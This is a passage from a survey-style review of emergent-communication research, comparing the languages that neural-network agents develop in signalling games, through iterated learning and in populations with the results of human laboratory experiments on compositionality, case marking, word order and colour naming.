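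The survey also finds that regularising the listener or resetting it periodically is effective. Bailey and colleagues suggest that this pushes the speaker towards a language that others can learn quickly. This is the clearest case of a change to the agents' training putting pressure on the language, because a new or forgetful listener is part of the speaker's environment.

Bailey and colleagues describe the relative merits of different network architectures as underexplored, especially for the Transformer, which dominates the rest of deep learning. They warn that the field relies heavily on small models and simple worlds, often with objects supplied as ready-made lists of attributes, and that this may limit how far its conclusions apply. Kottur's agents, for example, had memory layers of 50 units, those in the 2022 experiments of Rita and colleagues had 128, and the largest of Resnick's networks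 had under two million weights. Resnick and colleagues predicted that much larger networks would memorise instead of learning rules, but this question is still open. The remedy that worked best, retraining a listener after every step of the speaker, also takes more computation as the listener grows.

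## Generations and communities of deep agents

In the 2022 experiments on co-adaptation, speakers developed their most structured codes when their listener was repeatedly reset to random weights. Researchers had already been using such resets for several years to simulate generations of deep learning agents. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes two ways to do this. Some researchers periodically reset the weights of certain agents, so that the remaining agents must communicate with beginners. Others have new agents learn from the previous generation's messages, as in Kirby's and Smith's simulations.

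### One speaker and fifty listeners

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, replaced only the listener. Each object had one of eight colours and one of four shapes, and each message was two letters from an alphabet of eight. The listener picked the target from five candidates, and both agents learned by REINFORCE.

Li and Bowling first checked that structure makes a language easier to teach. They wrote a perfectly compositional language and made 100 others by shuffling its messages among the objects, which lowered the average topographic similarity from 1 to 0.13. New listeners learned the compositional language much faster than the shuffled ones.

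They then trained each speaker with 50 listeners, replacing the listener after every 6,000 training steps. In the comparison runs, the speaker kept one listener for all 300,000 steps. Across 1,000 runs of each kind, both arrangements reached about 97 per cent success. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with new listeners and fell to 0.51 without them. The languages also became easier to teach when listeners were replaced, and harder when the pair stayed fixed.

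The gain was modest. Fixed pairs scored 0.51, far above the shuffled languages, so most of the structure came from ordinary training. Individual languages also varied widely. One of the better runs with new listeners scored 0.97, and its language had a different first letter for each colour and a different second letter or letters for each shape. The best language from a fixed pair scored 0.83 and used the same message for a green triangle and a pink one.

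A community of listeners weakened the effect, though Li and Bowling had expected it to strengthen it. Topographic similarity was 0.57 with two listeners, replaced alternately, and about 0.56 with ten. When they replaced all the listeners at once, it returned to 0.59 in communities of either size.

Li and Bowling traced this to the sudden drop in success that a new listener causes. Replacing a lone listener cut success to 20 per cent, which is chance with five candidates. Replacing one of two cut it to about 55 per cent, and replacing one of ten to about 82 per cent, because the other listeners still understood the speaker. When the ordinary reward falls sharply, the usual bonus for varied messages outweighs it, so the speaker chooses more randomly and can abandon an old convention for one that beginners learn faster. With half the bonus, Li and Bowling could not see the effect of new listeners,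 so the effect depended on how the training method was set.

### Stopping the learner early

Li and Bowling's speaker never had to learn the language from another agent. Ren and colleagues replaced both the speaker and the listener in every generation, and each new speaker learned from the previous one. The agents communicated about objects with two attributes of eight values each, and a run lasted 80 generations.

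Each generation has three phases. In the learning phase, a new speaker learns by supervised training from a record of objects and the messages its predecessor sent for them. A new listener then learns by playing the game with this speaker, whose weights stay fixed. In the interaction phase, both agents play and learn by REINFORCE, so messages that stand for several objects lose reward and tend to disappear. In the transmission phase, the speaker names every object, and the program records the results for the next generation and then erases both agents.

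Unlike Kirby's rule learner, none of these steps searches for reusable parts. To find out whether networks favour structure anyway, Ren and colleagues taught fresh agents languages whose topographic similarity ranged from 0.21 to 1. Speakers and listeners both learned the more structured languages faster. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of such languages, in which similar objects have similar messages, so each example helps agents learn others.

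When a speaker studied a poorly structured language, the topographic similarity of its own messages first rose above that of the language, then fell back to match it. A speaker that stops studying early therefore speaks a more structured language than the one it was taught. This preference for structure comes from the way networks learn, whereas in Smith's simulations the experimenter wrote it into the learning rule. The experimenter does, however, choose when the networks stop learning.

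The table shows how the length of the speaker's study affected the results. Success is the average for the last ten generations.

| Rounds of study | Success | Topographic similarity, generations 1–10 | Topographic similarity, generations 71–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 93% | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 1,500 | 96% | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 96% | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 8,000 | 95% | 0.44 | 0.84 |

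After 100 rounds, a speaker has learned almost nothing from its predecessor, so improvements can't accumulate. After 8,000 rounds, it closely reproduces its predecessor's language, including the oddities, and each generation adds little.

Ren and colleagues compare the short study period to the transmission bottleneck, but it limits the amount of training rather than the share of the language that learners see. Smith's learners saw only about 60 per cent of the language. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, 1,500 rounds of study show each of the 64 objects at least 23 times on average, so the best-performing speakers had plenty of evidence about every object but too little training to memorise it all.

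The languages also helped agents to communicate about new objects. When Ren and colleagues withheld 8 of the 64 objects from training, agents succeeded with them 85 per cent of the time if both speaker and listener were replaced in every generation, 60 per cent if only the speaker was, 9 per cent if only the listener was, and 14 per cent if neither was. With half of the objects withheld, success fell to 56 per cent if both were replaced and 10 per cent if neither was.

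Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between topographic similarity and success on withheld objects. Their runs differed in how long the agents had studied, so the correlation may partly reflect the effect of study on both measures. Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no such link in their 2020 experiments, which compared runs with identical settings.

The network's preference for structure also depends on how the experimenter presents the objects. Ren's agents received each object as a list with a separate block for each attribute, which already divides the meaning into parts. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) compared several input formats. Structure increased over the generations when the agents received images or lists of this kind, but not with every format. Fixed pairs of agents never developed a compositional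 language with any format. Each condition had only one run because the training was slow.

### Photographs, harder tasks and more agents

These worlds had a few dozen objects. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, argue that findings from such small games may not generalize. They used 1.4 million photographs from the ImageNet collection and 200,000 celebrity faces, which a fixed, previously trained network turned into lists of numbers. Messages were ten symbols long with a vocabulary of 20, which allows about 10¹³ messages, so the agents had no shortage of them.

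Harder games made training unstable. When the researchers raised the number of candidate photographs from 20 to 1,024, average success in training fell from 98.9 to 76.0 per cent, with large differences between runs. To steady training, they kept a copy of the speaker whose weights were a slow-moving average of the speaker's recent weights, and penalised the speaker whenever its choices moved away from the copy's. With this penalty, average success was 99.8 per cent with 20 candidates and 98.3 per cent with 1,024.

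The harder games also produced better codes, but the difference appeared only in a hard test. Pairs trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates all scored above 99.7 per cent on new photographs when tested with 16 candidates. When tested with 1,024, they scored 87.4, 93.3 and 96.1 per cent respectively.

Topographic similarity did not predict these differences. Its correlation with success on new photographs was below 0.1 in both collections. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest several reasons, including synonyms and the possibility that agents describe features of a face that no human annotator listed. They proposed instead measuring how well new listeners learn other tasks from a frozen speaker's messages. In one such task, new listeners correctly identified the person in a photograph 16 per cent of the time when the speaker had trained with 16 candidates and 44 per cent when it had trained with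 1,024. Results on such tasks correlated with success on new photographs at above 0.9.

Even the best codes depended on the kind of pictures on which they had developed. The success rate of agents trained on ImageNet fell from 96 to 37 per cent when the researchers tested them on faces. Two pairs that differed by only 0.23 percentage points on ImageNet scored 28 and 68 per cent on faces, so pairs with similar success can have very different codes.

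The researchers then trained populations of 10 or 50 speakers and as many listeners, pairing them at random at every step. Training ten pairs together takes about as much computation as training ten separate pairs and keeping the best one, so they used that best pair as a comparison. The table shows success on new photographs and how much it dropped when the researchers added noise to the pictures.

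| Agents | New faces | Drop with noise, faces | New ImageNet photographs | Drop with noise, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 37.9% | 96.1% | 18.9% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 35.8% | 97.6% | 27.8% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 37.6% | 95.8% | 14.6% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 38.9% | 95.3% | 15.2% |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8% | 32.7% | 96.7% | 12.9% |

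Adding agents brought no consistent benefit. Fifty pairs did slightly worse than ten on both collections by both measures. The last row gives the results when speakers also learned from one another. At regular intervals, the program picked several speakers at random and trained the others to reproduce the messages of the one with the best recent record. This improved all four results for the 50 pairs. Having several listeners vote on each answer improved them slightly more.

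Chaabouni and colleagues also tested Li and Bowling's resets on faces. With a single pair of agents, replacing the listener every 51,000 steps raised success on new faces from 89.0 to 92.2 per cent and cut the drop in success caused by noise from 37.9 to 18.3 per cent. Replacing one random listener at a time in a population made no consistent difference, which agrees with Li and Bowling's finding that gradual turnover has little effect. Resets never helped new listeners learn other tasks faster.

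### Larger groups of people

The population result was unexpected because larger human communities tend to have more regular grammars. But larger communities also usually have looser social networks and more adult second-language speakers. *Larger communities create more systematic languages* (Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, 2019) isolated the effect of size in a laboratory experiment.

In one experiment, 144 Dutch speakers formed 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight, and each group invented its own language to describe scenes. In each scene, one of four unfamiliar shapes moved across the screen at some angle. One person typed a label, using 15 letters and a hyphen, and a partner had to find the scene among eight. People changed partners every round. The number of scenes grew from 8 to 23 over the first six rounds, and the experiment lasted 16 rounds, two of them individual tests. Each scene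 also had its own blue pattern, so a group could have given every scene an unrelated name.

Raviv and colleagues used a measure of structure similar to topographic similarity. Structure increased in both conditions, but faster in the groups of eight, whose final languages scored 0.11 higher on average. Some groups of four never developed a systematic language, while the groups of eight all reached similar levels of structure. The larger groups agreed on labels as well as the smaller ones did, although each person had seven partners instead of three and met each about half as often.

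Raviv and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. A group of eight starts with more competing labels for each scene, which makes it harder to remember who says what and more useful to find a rule. In their data, more variety in one round predicted a larger increase in structure in the next. Once the analysis included variety, the number of times partners had already met had no significant additional effect. The evidence on variety is mixed, though. An earlier study states its conclusion in its title, *Speaker Input Variability Does Not Explain Why Larger Populations Have Simpler Languages*. Raviv and colleagues reply that previous tests of this idea had people learn individually and did not examine how structure emerges in a new language.

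In a companion experiment, *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari found that groups of four people developed compositional languages with no new learners. Each person talked to several partners, and the set of scenes they had to describe kept growing. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues had found in 2015 that pairs of people developed compositional languages when new pairs kept inheriting them, but not when the same two people kept talking to each other. Raviv and her colleagues attribute compression to limited memory, which can be strained both by inheriting a language and by talking to several people.

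### Why more deep agents did not help

Deep agents may lack the memory limits that push people towards a shared language. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, argue that neural networks usually have enough capacity to memorise a separate language for every partner. For example, if ten speakers each had their own names for 64 objects, a listener would have to store 640 names. A shared language with eight colour words and eight shape words needs only 16. The shared language is much easier for a person to remember, but a network that can store all 640 names doesn't need it.

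Galke and colleagues therefore suggest giving agents too little capacity to memorise every partner's names. Nobody had established how small that capacity must be. Resnick and colleagues had looked for the size above which networks memorise instead of learning rules, but had not found it.

Galke and colleagues also object that most deep agents only speak or only listen, whereas people do both. An agent that only speaks is never exposed to the different words that others use. They propose that each agent use the same weights for both roles, so that learning to understand a message also changes what the agent would say.

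Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, questioned making all agents alike. They confirmed that larger populations of identical agents did not develop more structured languages, but found that larger populations did when the agents learned at different speeds. The standard simulation had left out this variation, which is found in any real community. The Bayesian models made a similar simplification by giving every learner the same prior.

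Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multiagent Communication*, responded differently to the same negative results, by changing who adapts to whom. They paired each sender with its own receiver and limited how far agents adapted to members of other pairs. With this change, larger populations developed more compositional languages. Each network still had only one role, so the study did not test whether agents should alternate between speaking and listening.

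### The naming game

Older simulations used populations in which every agent both speaks and listens. The naming game, one of the most widely used, grew out of Luc Steels's work in the mid-1990s. In a common version, each agent keeps a table of the words it knows for each object, with a score between 0 and 1 for each word. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random and shows them some objects. The speaker chooses an object and says its highest-scoring word for that object, or invents a word if it has none. The listener points to the object it associates with the word.

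If the listener is right, both agents raise that word's score and lower the scores of other words for the same object. If the listener is wrong, the speaker lowers the word's score, and the listener learns which object the speaker meant and adds the word to its table.

De Beule and Bergen's agents updated their scores in this way after a success. Their formulas can also be written as

word used: s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

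competing word: s + 0.2 × (0 − s).

Each score moves a fifth of the way towards 1 or 0. If an agent starts with "bo" and "ti" both at 0.5, two successes with "bo" bring the scores to 0.68 and 0.32. From then on the agent says "bo" itself, so its partners hear "bo" more often and their scores shift too. A word that gains a small lead by chance can spread this way to the whole population without anyone directing it.

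The formulas closely resemble the standard update in reinforcement learning with a table:

new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value).

In 2022 Van Eecke, Beuls and colleagues recast the naming game as a multi-agent reinforcement learning problem in *Language games meet multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Objects are states, words are actions, and a word's score estimates the reward for using it. The one mismatch is that a plain reinforcement learner changes only the value of the action it took, while an agent in the naming game also lowers the scores of words that nobody said. This is a bias against synonyms, like the one Smith expressed as α > β.

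Like urn learners, these agents treat every object separately, so the game can explain how a population agrees on its words but not how words come to have parts. The agents also cannot handle photographs they have never seen, since these have no entry in the table.

### Agents that both speak and listen

Toquebiau and colleagues built a version of this game for deep agents. In each interaction, the program draws two agents from the population and shows them the same scene of two to ten objects. The speaker sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 100, and the listener picks an object.

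Each agent uses the same two small networks for speaking and listening, one to represent objects and the other to represent symbols. Together they measure how well a symbol fits an object. The listener picks the object that best fits the symbol. The speaker favours symbols that fit the target better than they fit the other objects, so its choice depends on which other objects are present.

After a success, the speaker's REINFORCE update strengthens the link between the target and the symbol it sent. This also weakens the target's links to other symbols, because the speaker's probabilities must add up to 1, whereas the naming game needs a separate rule to weaken them. The listener always learns which object was the target. It also learns to imitate the speaker, becoming more likely to send the same symbol if it were in the speaker's place.

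Toquebiau and colleagues measured conventionality, the probability that two randomly chosen agents would send the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. If seven of ten agents would send one symbol and the other three would send another, conventionality is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 53 per cent. For comparison, they trained populations in which half of the agents always spoke and the other half always listened. The table shows averages over ten runs with ten agents, after two million interactions.

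| Pictures | Objects in scene | Both roles: success | Both roles: conventionality | Fixed roles: success | Fixed roles: conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | 3 | 99.1% | 93.2% | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| Objects in everyday photographs | 2 | 99.6% | 94.1% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
| Celebrity faces | 10 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Everyday scenes | 10 | 96.5% | 81.9% | 82.6% | 10.1% |

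Agents with fixed roles understood one another well, but the population had no common language. Each listener had learned every speaker's separate vocabulary, as Galke and colleagues had predicted for networks with ample memory. Agents with fixed roles also learned more slowly. When communicating about faces, they needed about 20 million interactions to reach 95 per cent success, while agents that both spoke and listened needed about 500,000. At that level of success, conventionality was 16 per cent among agents with fixed roles and 74 per cent among agents with both roles.

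The main comparison changes two things at once, because agents with fixed roles did not imitate. Further runs on faces separate the two factors.

| | Without imitation | With imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles | 68.4% | 82.7% |
| Fixed roles | 13.8% | 18.9% |

Letting agents play both roles raised conventionality by more than 50 points, with or without imitation. Imitation added 14 points for agents with both roles and 5 for agents with one. These experiments do not show how much of the effect of playing both roles comes from sharing weights between them, since no agents played both roles with separate networks. Results from the earlier grid-world agents of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suggest that playing both roles may not be enough to produce a shared language, since both members of a pair sent and received signals but still ended up with two languages.

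Vocabulary size mattered much less when agents had both roles. Toquebiau and colleagues varied it from 2 to 500 symbols. With ten symbols, the agents succeeded at the task on faces only 76 per cent of the time. With 35 or more available, agents with both roles regularly used only 31 to 35 symbols. Agents with fixed roles used more symbols as the vocabulary grew, and their conventionality fell from 81 per cent with ten symbols to 6 per cent with 500. A designer could therefore make fixed-role agents agree by restricting the vocabulary, but only to a size that also reduced their success.

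The method also worked in much larger populations. These experiments used photographs of everyday objects and an average of 100,000 interactions per agent.

| Agents | Total interactions | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 5 million | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 95.9% | 92.0% |

Any two agents met about 11,000 times on average in the smallest population and about 100 times in the largest. The largest population agreed on its symbols just as well but took longer.

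Toquebiau and colleagues then tested whether shared conventions help new agents learn. They trained populations of 100 agents on colours, varying the weight of imitation, until the agents reached 95 per cent success. They then added one new agent, which only listened. It needed about 10,000 interactions to reach 95 per cent in populations that had not imitated, and fewer than 5,000 in those that had imitated most strongly. A newcomer to a conventional population has fewer symbols to learn and hears each used more consistently. Unlike Li and Bowling's listeners, who learned faster because messages had regular parts, these newcomers learned faster because speakers agreed. On faces, however, the strongest imitation setting reduced success to 89 per cent while raising conventionality to 87 per cent.

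Deep learning researchers normally let two agents play a batch of rounds, often between 32 and 1,024, before updating the weights once from the average. Toquebiau and colleagues instead updated after every interaction. When they tried batches of 10, 100 and 500 with 100 agents on faces, success and conventionality both fell as the batches grew, even though they had chosen the best learning rate for each size.

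Part of the explanation is that larger batches mean fewer updates. All the populations had ten million interactions, which gives each agent about 200,000 updates without batches but only 400 with batches of 500. Larger batches also keep two agents together for longer, so they may adapt to each other instead of to the community. To test this, the researchers kept pairs together for the same number of rounds but updated them after each one. Success still fell as the pairs stayed together longer, though with 10 or 100 rounds these agents did better than those trained in batches. Batches, which engineers use to stabilize training, can therefore weaken a population's common language, just as a recurrent listener lengthened messages in the 2019 experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues.

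The symbols the agents agreed on did not correspond to single human concepts. When they communicated about faces, one symbol tended to go with people who were smiling, young and blond, and another with older men with grey hair. For instance, the agents used the second symbol to pick out an elderly man among younger people.

Every message in this model was a single symbol, so the languages had no parts to combine and could not become compositional. This limits the comparison with Raviv's groups. In that experiment, group size had no detectable effect on how well people agreed on their labels, and in Toquebiau's populations it had almost none on conventionality. Group size did affect the structure of people's labels, but one-symbol messages have no such structure to compare. Toquebiau and colleagues suggest giving the speaker a recurrent network so that it can send sequences of symbols. Researchers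 could then test whether larger communities of these agents also develop more systematic languages.

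## Both kinds of simulation measured against human languages and learners

Raviv's groups of people and Toquebiau's populations of deep agents did different tasks, so their results are only loosely comparable. A stricter test gives people the same task as the simulated learners. Researchers first applied this test to the hand-built models, after critics complained that the models had little to do with real speakers. The linguist Derek Bickerton likened the work to looking for car keys "where the street-lamps are". Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) responded in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* by running iterated learning with people.

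### Chains of human learners

Participants learned an "alien" language of written labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle moving horizontally, bouncing or spiralling. The first person in each chain learned random labels of two to four syllables. Everyone studied 14 pictures and then labelled all 27, and those answers became the next person's language. Each experiment had four chains of ten people. Nobody guessed that the labels came from an earlier participant, and many did not notice that the test included new pictures, so they were hardly trying to improve the language.

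| | Different labels at the start | Different labels after ten people, by chain |
|---|---|---|
| All labels passed on | 27 | 2, 4, 5, 4 |
| Ambiguous labels filtered out | 27 | 16, 12, 12, 23 |

In the first experiment, the average difference between one person's labels and the previous person's fell by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Late in some chains, people reproduced every label exactly, including those they had never studied. They could do this because the language had lost most of its words. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was called "tuge", everything that spiralled was called "poi", and bouncing things had one word for each shape. All four chains stopped distinguishing colours.

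The second experiment changed only the study material. If a label stood for several pictures, the researchers kept one of those pictures at random and withheld the rest, so an ambiguous label could not spread. These languages also became easier to learn, but this time because their labels developed meaningful parts. In one language, after nine people, nearly every label for a red object began with "r", and the endings "-ki", "-plo" and "-pilu" indicated the motion. The middle of the word indicated the shape, though less regularly.

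These results confirm the main prediction of Kirby's and Smith's hand-built models, that a language becomes more learnable and more structured when each learner sees only part of it. They also correct the models on one point. Smith had found that successful learners need a bias against homonyms, but the adults in the first experiment readily used one word for nine pictures. The filter, which Kirby and colleagues borrowed from an early hand-built model, had to take the place of the missing bias. In real life, the need to be understood presumably discourages homonyms.

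People were also much faster than the simulations. The example language had its three-part words by the sixth person, while Smith's networks ran for 200 generations. Adults who already speak a language built from prefixes and suffixes have a head start. Kirby and colleagues reply that participants were not just reproducing their native grammar, because similar people produced ambiguous words in one experiment and compound words in the other. The difference shows that the conditions of transmission matter, but not that people would have invented compound words without already knowing a language that has them.

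### Teaching a network a small language first

Deep agents that start from random symbols rarely develop anything like a subject or an object, so researchers cannot easily compare their codes with human grammar. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023), in *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*, avoided this problem by borrowing another laboratory method, in which volunteers learn a miniature language with some unpredictable features and researchers watch how they change it. The agents first learn such a language by supervised training. Pairs of agents then use it in a reconstruction game and learn by REINFORCE, with a reward that depends on how well the listener recovers the meaning, not on whether they keep the original grammar.

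A language can show who did what to whom by word order, as English does, or by case markers on nouns, as Russian does. The experiment concerned a well-known trade-off between the two, in which languages with freer word order tend to have more case marking. Fedzechkina, Newport and Jaeger had studied this in 2017 by teaching people one of two languages. Both put the verb last and marked two thirds of the objects. In one, the subject always came first. In the other, the subject and the object came first equally often, so "Tom Jerry chase" could mean that either was chasing the other unless the object was marked.

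Both kinds of learner started from these proportions, but the agents had 720 possible meanings to communicate instead of 120, because networks learn poorly from so few.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Dropped markers (14 of 20 shortened their sentences) | Dropped markers (17 of 20 pairs shortened theirs) |
| Free order | Mostly kept both orders and used markers more systematically | Mostly came to favour putting the object first, while markers fell from 67 to about 55% |
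| Markers in the free-order language | Depended on the order | Depended on the order |
| Sentences both shorter and clearer | Several people | One pair of 20 |

Supervised training alone changed almost nothing, since the agents matched the proportions in their input. Their language changed when they began to communicate with each other. Lian and colleagues had not coded any preference for short sentences, and the agents could use up to ten words when they needed three or four. The agents seem to have dropped redundant markers because a more uniform language was easier for both of them to maintain, much as Kharitonov's agents avoided surplus information.

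After supervised training, the agents understood only 38.7 per cent of new sentences in the free-order language, whereas people who learned the same kind of language understood 96 per cent. Most of the agents' shortfall reflects poor generalisation, since they reached 85 per cent on meanings from their training. Lian and colleagues attribute the low score to the language's ambiguity, but a perfect listener would understand the two thirds of sentences that are marked and guess half of the rest correctly, scoring 83 per cent. Communication raised the agents' success on new meanings to 61.5 per cent, but most pairs' languages collapsed near the end of training, so the comparison with people uses the stage before the collapse.

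Lian's (2025) doctoral thesis on this line of work, *Emergence of linguistic universals in neural agents via artificial language learning*, describes an earlier attempt that did not produce the human pattern. Agents passed on a language for giving directions, such as "up 2 left 3 down 1", by iterated learning without ever having to be understood. Redundant languages, with both fixed order and markers, survived for generations. To imitate human laziness, the researchers made each speaker generate several sentences and pass on the shortest. From about the fifth generation, speakers left out whole phrases instead of the redundant markers, and listeners could no longer recover the route. In the later study, agents had to be understood, and much of the human pattern emerged without a hard-coded preference for brevity. The two studies also used different networks and languages, so communication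 may not account for the whole difference. Lian then found the trade-off in agents that both speak and listen, and in groups of them.

### Marking only the surprising objects

Many languages use a case marker only where the listener might confuse the subject with the object. Spanish has "Pepe ve la película" for "Pepe sees the film", but "Pepe ve a la actriz" for "Pepe sees the actress", because people more often see than are seen. Linguists call this differential case marking, and they disagree about whether it comes from learning a language or from using it. In a 2012 experiment, people who only learned a miniature language began to mark unusual objects more often. Smith and Culbertson repeated the work in 2020 with more than 300 people and found no reliable effect from learning alone, but they did find the effect when participants used the language to communicate with a simple chatbot.

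In *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents*, Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2025) tested this question with neural networks. Human volunteers already know that bakers act and cakes do not, but the networks started with random representations of 20 entities. They had only the data to learn from, in which ten entities appeared in both roles and ten in just one. Any effect must therefore come from how typical an entity is in its role, not from knowledge about living things.

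The results agree with Smith and Culbertson. The agents showed no differential marking after supervised training, but after communicating they used markers significantly more often for meanings in which either entity could have played either role, in all three languages tested. However, people added markers while communicating, whereas the agents dropped them, though somewhat less often where confusion was possible. When the language started with a slight majority of subject-first sentences, the agents made that order nearly universal and relied on it.

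The experiment's design also helped produce the effect. When the training language marked only half of the objects, the agents tended to stop using markers, so Lian and colleagues raised the proportion to about two thirds. After communication, between a fifth and a quarter of the agents' sentences were ungrammatical, and the researchers left these out of their analysis. The experiment supports the claim that communication can produce differential marking in agents that have no concept of animacy. It is weak evidence about why people add markers, because the agents did not add them. Lestrade's earlier hand-built model also produced differential marking, but Lestrade had programmed the marking strategies into the agents.

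### Keeping related words close together

People prefer word orders that keep a verb near its subject and object, a tendency linguists call dependency length minimisation. Zhang and colleagues used the same teach-then-communicate design to look for its causes. In their miniature languages, either the subject or the object had a three-word description. The table gives the total number of steps from the verb to the two nouns for a scene in which Tom chases Jerry, who is by a frozen river.

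| | Short phrase first | Long phrase first |
|---|---|---|
| Verb first | chase Tom Jerry by frozen river: 1 + 2 = 3 | chase Jerry by frozen river Tom: 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Verb last | Tom frozen river by Jerry chase: 5 + 1 = 6 | frozen river by Jerry Tom chase: 2 + 1 = 3 |

To keep related words close together, a speaker must put the short phrase first when the verb comes first, and the long phrase first when the verb comes last. People who learn such languages in the laboratory shift towards these orders, whatever their native language.

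At first, the agents did not favour short distances between related words. When some scenes had a described subject and others a described object, each pair settled on a single order for everything, so about half of its sentences had long distances. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the half of the scenes with a described subject, so that one order could be both regular and short. With the verb first, 89 per cent of sentences now had the short distances. The figure rose by 6 points when noise hid about one word in ten from the listener, by 9 when the speaker's hidden layer was half as large, and by 11 with both. In languages with the verb last, however, agents chose the longer distances, because they preferred to say the short phrase first. The noise and the smaller hidden layer correspond to human inattention and limited memory, but neither produced the human preference for short distances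 in both kinds of language.

The impatient listener from *LazImpa*, which guesses the meaning after every word, worked. Speakers who were rewarded more for being understood early chose the shorter distances more often than speakers with an ordinary listener, by 35 percentage points when the verb came first and 48 when it came last. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping the verb near its nouns leaves the listener uncertain for less time, though they did not trace how this happened inside the networks.

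This success required larger networks and a lower learning rate, and it occurred only with plain recurrent networks, because gated ones (whose units control what they remember) never communicated reliably with an impatient listener. The researchers also could not train agents with this listener on the full set of scenes. The agents therefore showed the human preference only in a world simplified to remove the conflict between that preference and a regular word order, which people manage to resolve.

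### Names for colours

Colour allows a broader comparison, because the World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrial societies name 330 standard colour chips. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had a deep-learning speaker name a chip with one of 1,024 words and a listener pick that chip from a pair. The agents learned no human language beforehand. The researchers varied how similar the two colours could be.

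They judged each naming system by two quantities. Its complexity is the number of bits that a word carries about the colour the speaker has in mind, so four clear-cut, equally common words have a complexity of 2 bits. Its accuracy is the number of bits that the word carries about the actual colours, which determines how well an ideal listener can recover the speaker's meaning. The best possible systems minimise

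complexity − β × accuracy,

where β, which is at least 1, sets how much accuracy counts. Solving this for every β gives a curve showing the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. Human languages lie close to it, as earlier work had established, and so did the agents' systems. Both also occupied the same narrow stretch of low complexity, from 0.84 to about 2.7 bits.

The game's requirements do not explain why the agents stopped there. The table compares the most successful pair of agents at three settings with the least complex system that won every round, which Chaabouni and colleagues built with a standard clustering program. Higher settings required the two colours to differ more.

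| Setting | Agents' success | Agents' complexity | Complexity needed to win every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.5% | 2.50 bits | 5.39 bits |
| 50 | 98.8% | 2.68 bits | 3.75 bits |
| 80 | 98.8% | 2.24 bits | 3.12 bits |

The agents gave up some reward and kept a simpler vocabulary. When the researchers made the messages more continuous, the naming systems grew more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming comes from the discreteness of words rather than from human biology. They compare deep networks to animal models in medicine, which are useful because nobody designed them to show the result. Human biology still influenced the simulation, however, because the agents received each colour as a point in a space that engineers designed to match human vision.

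Efficiency was also an easy test to pass. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial systems by placing 3 to 10 colour words at random among the chips and letting each word cover the colours around it. Nearly all were efficient, and on average they were more efficient than the human languages, but 38 per cent did not resemble any language in the survey. Chaabouni and colleagues had noted that their agents' categories differed somewhat from human ones.

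Carlsson and colleagues therefore looked for a process that would produce human-like systems without a built-in definition of efficiency. They used Ren and colleagues' generational method with small networks of 25 hidden units. Each new speaker learned from 300 randomly drawn examples of its predecessor's colour names, which cover at most about 60 per cent of the chips. The agents then played a game in which the reward was higher the closer the listener's choice was to the right colour. A choice 10 units away in the colour space earned 0.90 of the full reward, and one 50 units away earned 0.08.

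In 900 runs, the resulting systems were about as efficient as the random ones and closer to real languages. They stayed within the human range of complexity even when the agents had 100 words available. Neither iterated learning nor communication alone produced both efficiency and similarity to real languages as clearly. Combining the two had already worked in Ren's small world of two attributes, and here the combination passed a test against human data. Similarly, in a 2013 experiment, chains of people who started from random colour categories moved towards the systems found in the survey.

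### Easier languages, and models that have read human text

Some similarities between people and neural networks appear without any adjustment to the networks. Raviv and colleagues had taught people artificial languages with different amounts of structure, and people learned the more structured ones better and extended them to new items more consistently. Galke, Ram and Raviv repeated the study with small recurrent networks trained from scratch and with GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, all three kinds of learner benefited from structure, and the networks' answers for new items came closer to people's as the languages became more structured. People and networks therefore share the advantage of structure that iterated learning relies on, although the networks could eventually memorise unstructured languages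 too.

The studies above each check for one human trait. Boldt and Mortensen's 2025 search for the most human-like emergent language instead scored likeness as a whole. A program varied the settings of a signalling game to produce different languages. To score each language, the researchers trained a language model on it and then on human text. The better the model predicted human text, the more human-like they judged the emergent language to be. Such a score can guide a search through thousands of settings, but it measures how useful a language is as initial training for a neural network, not whether the language has human traits such as case markers or short words for common things.

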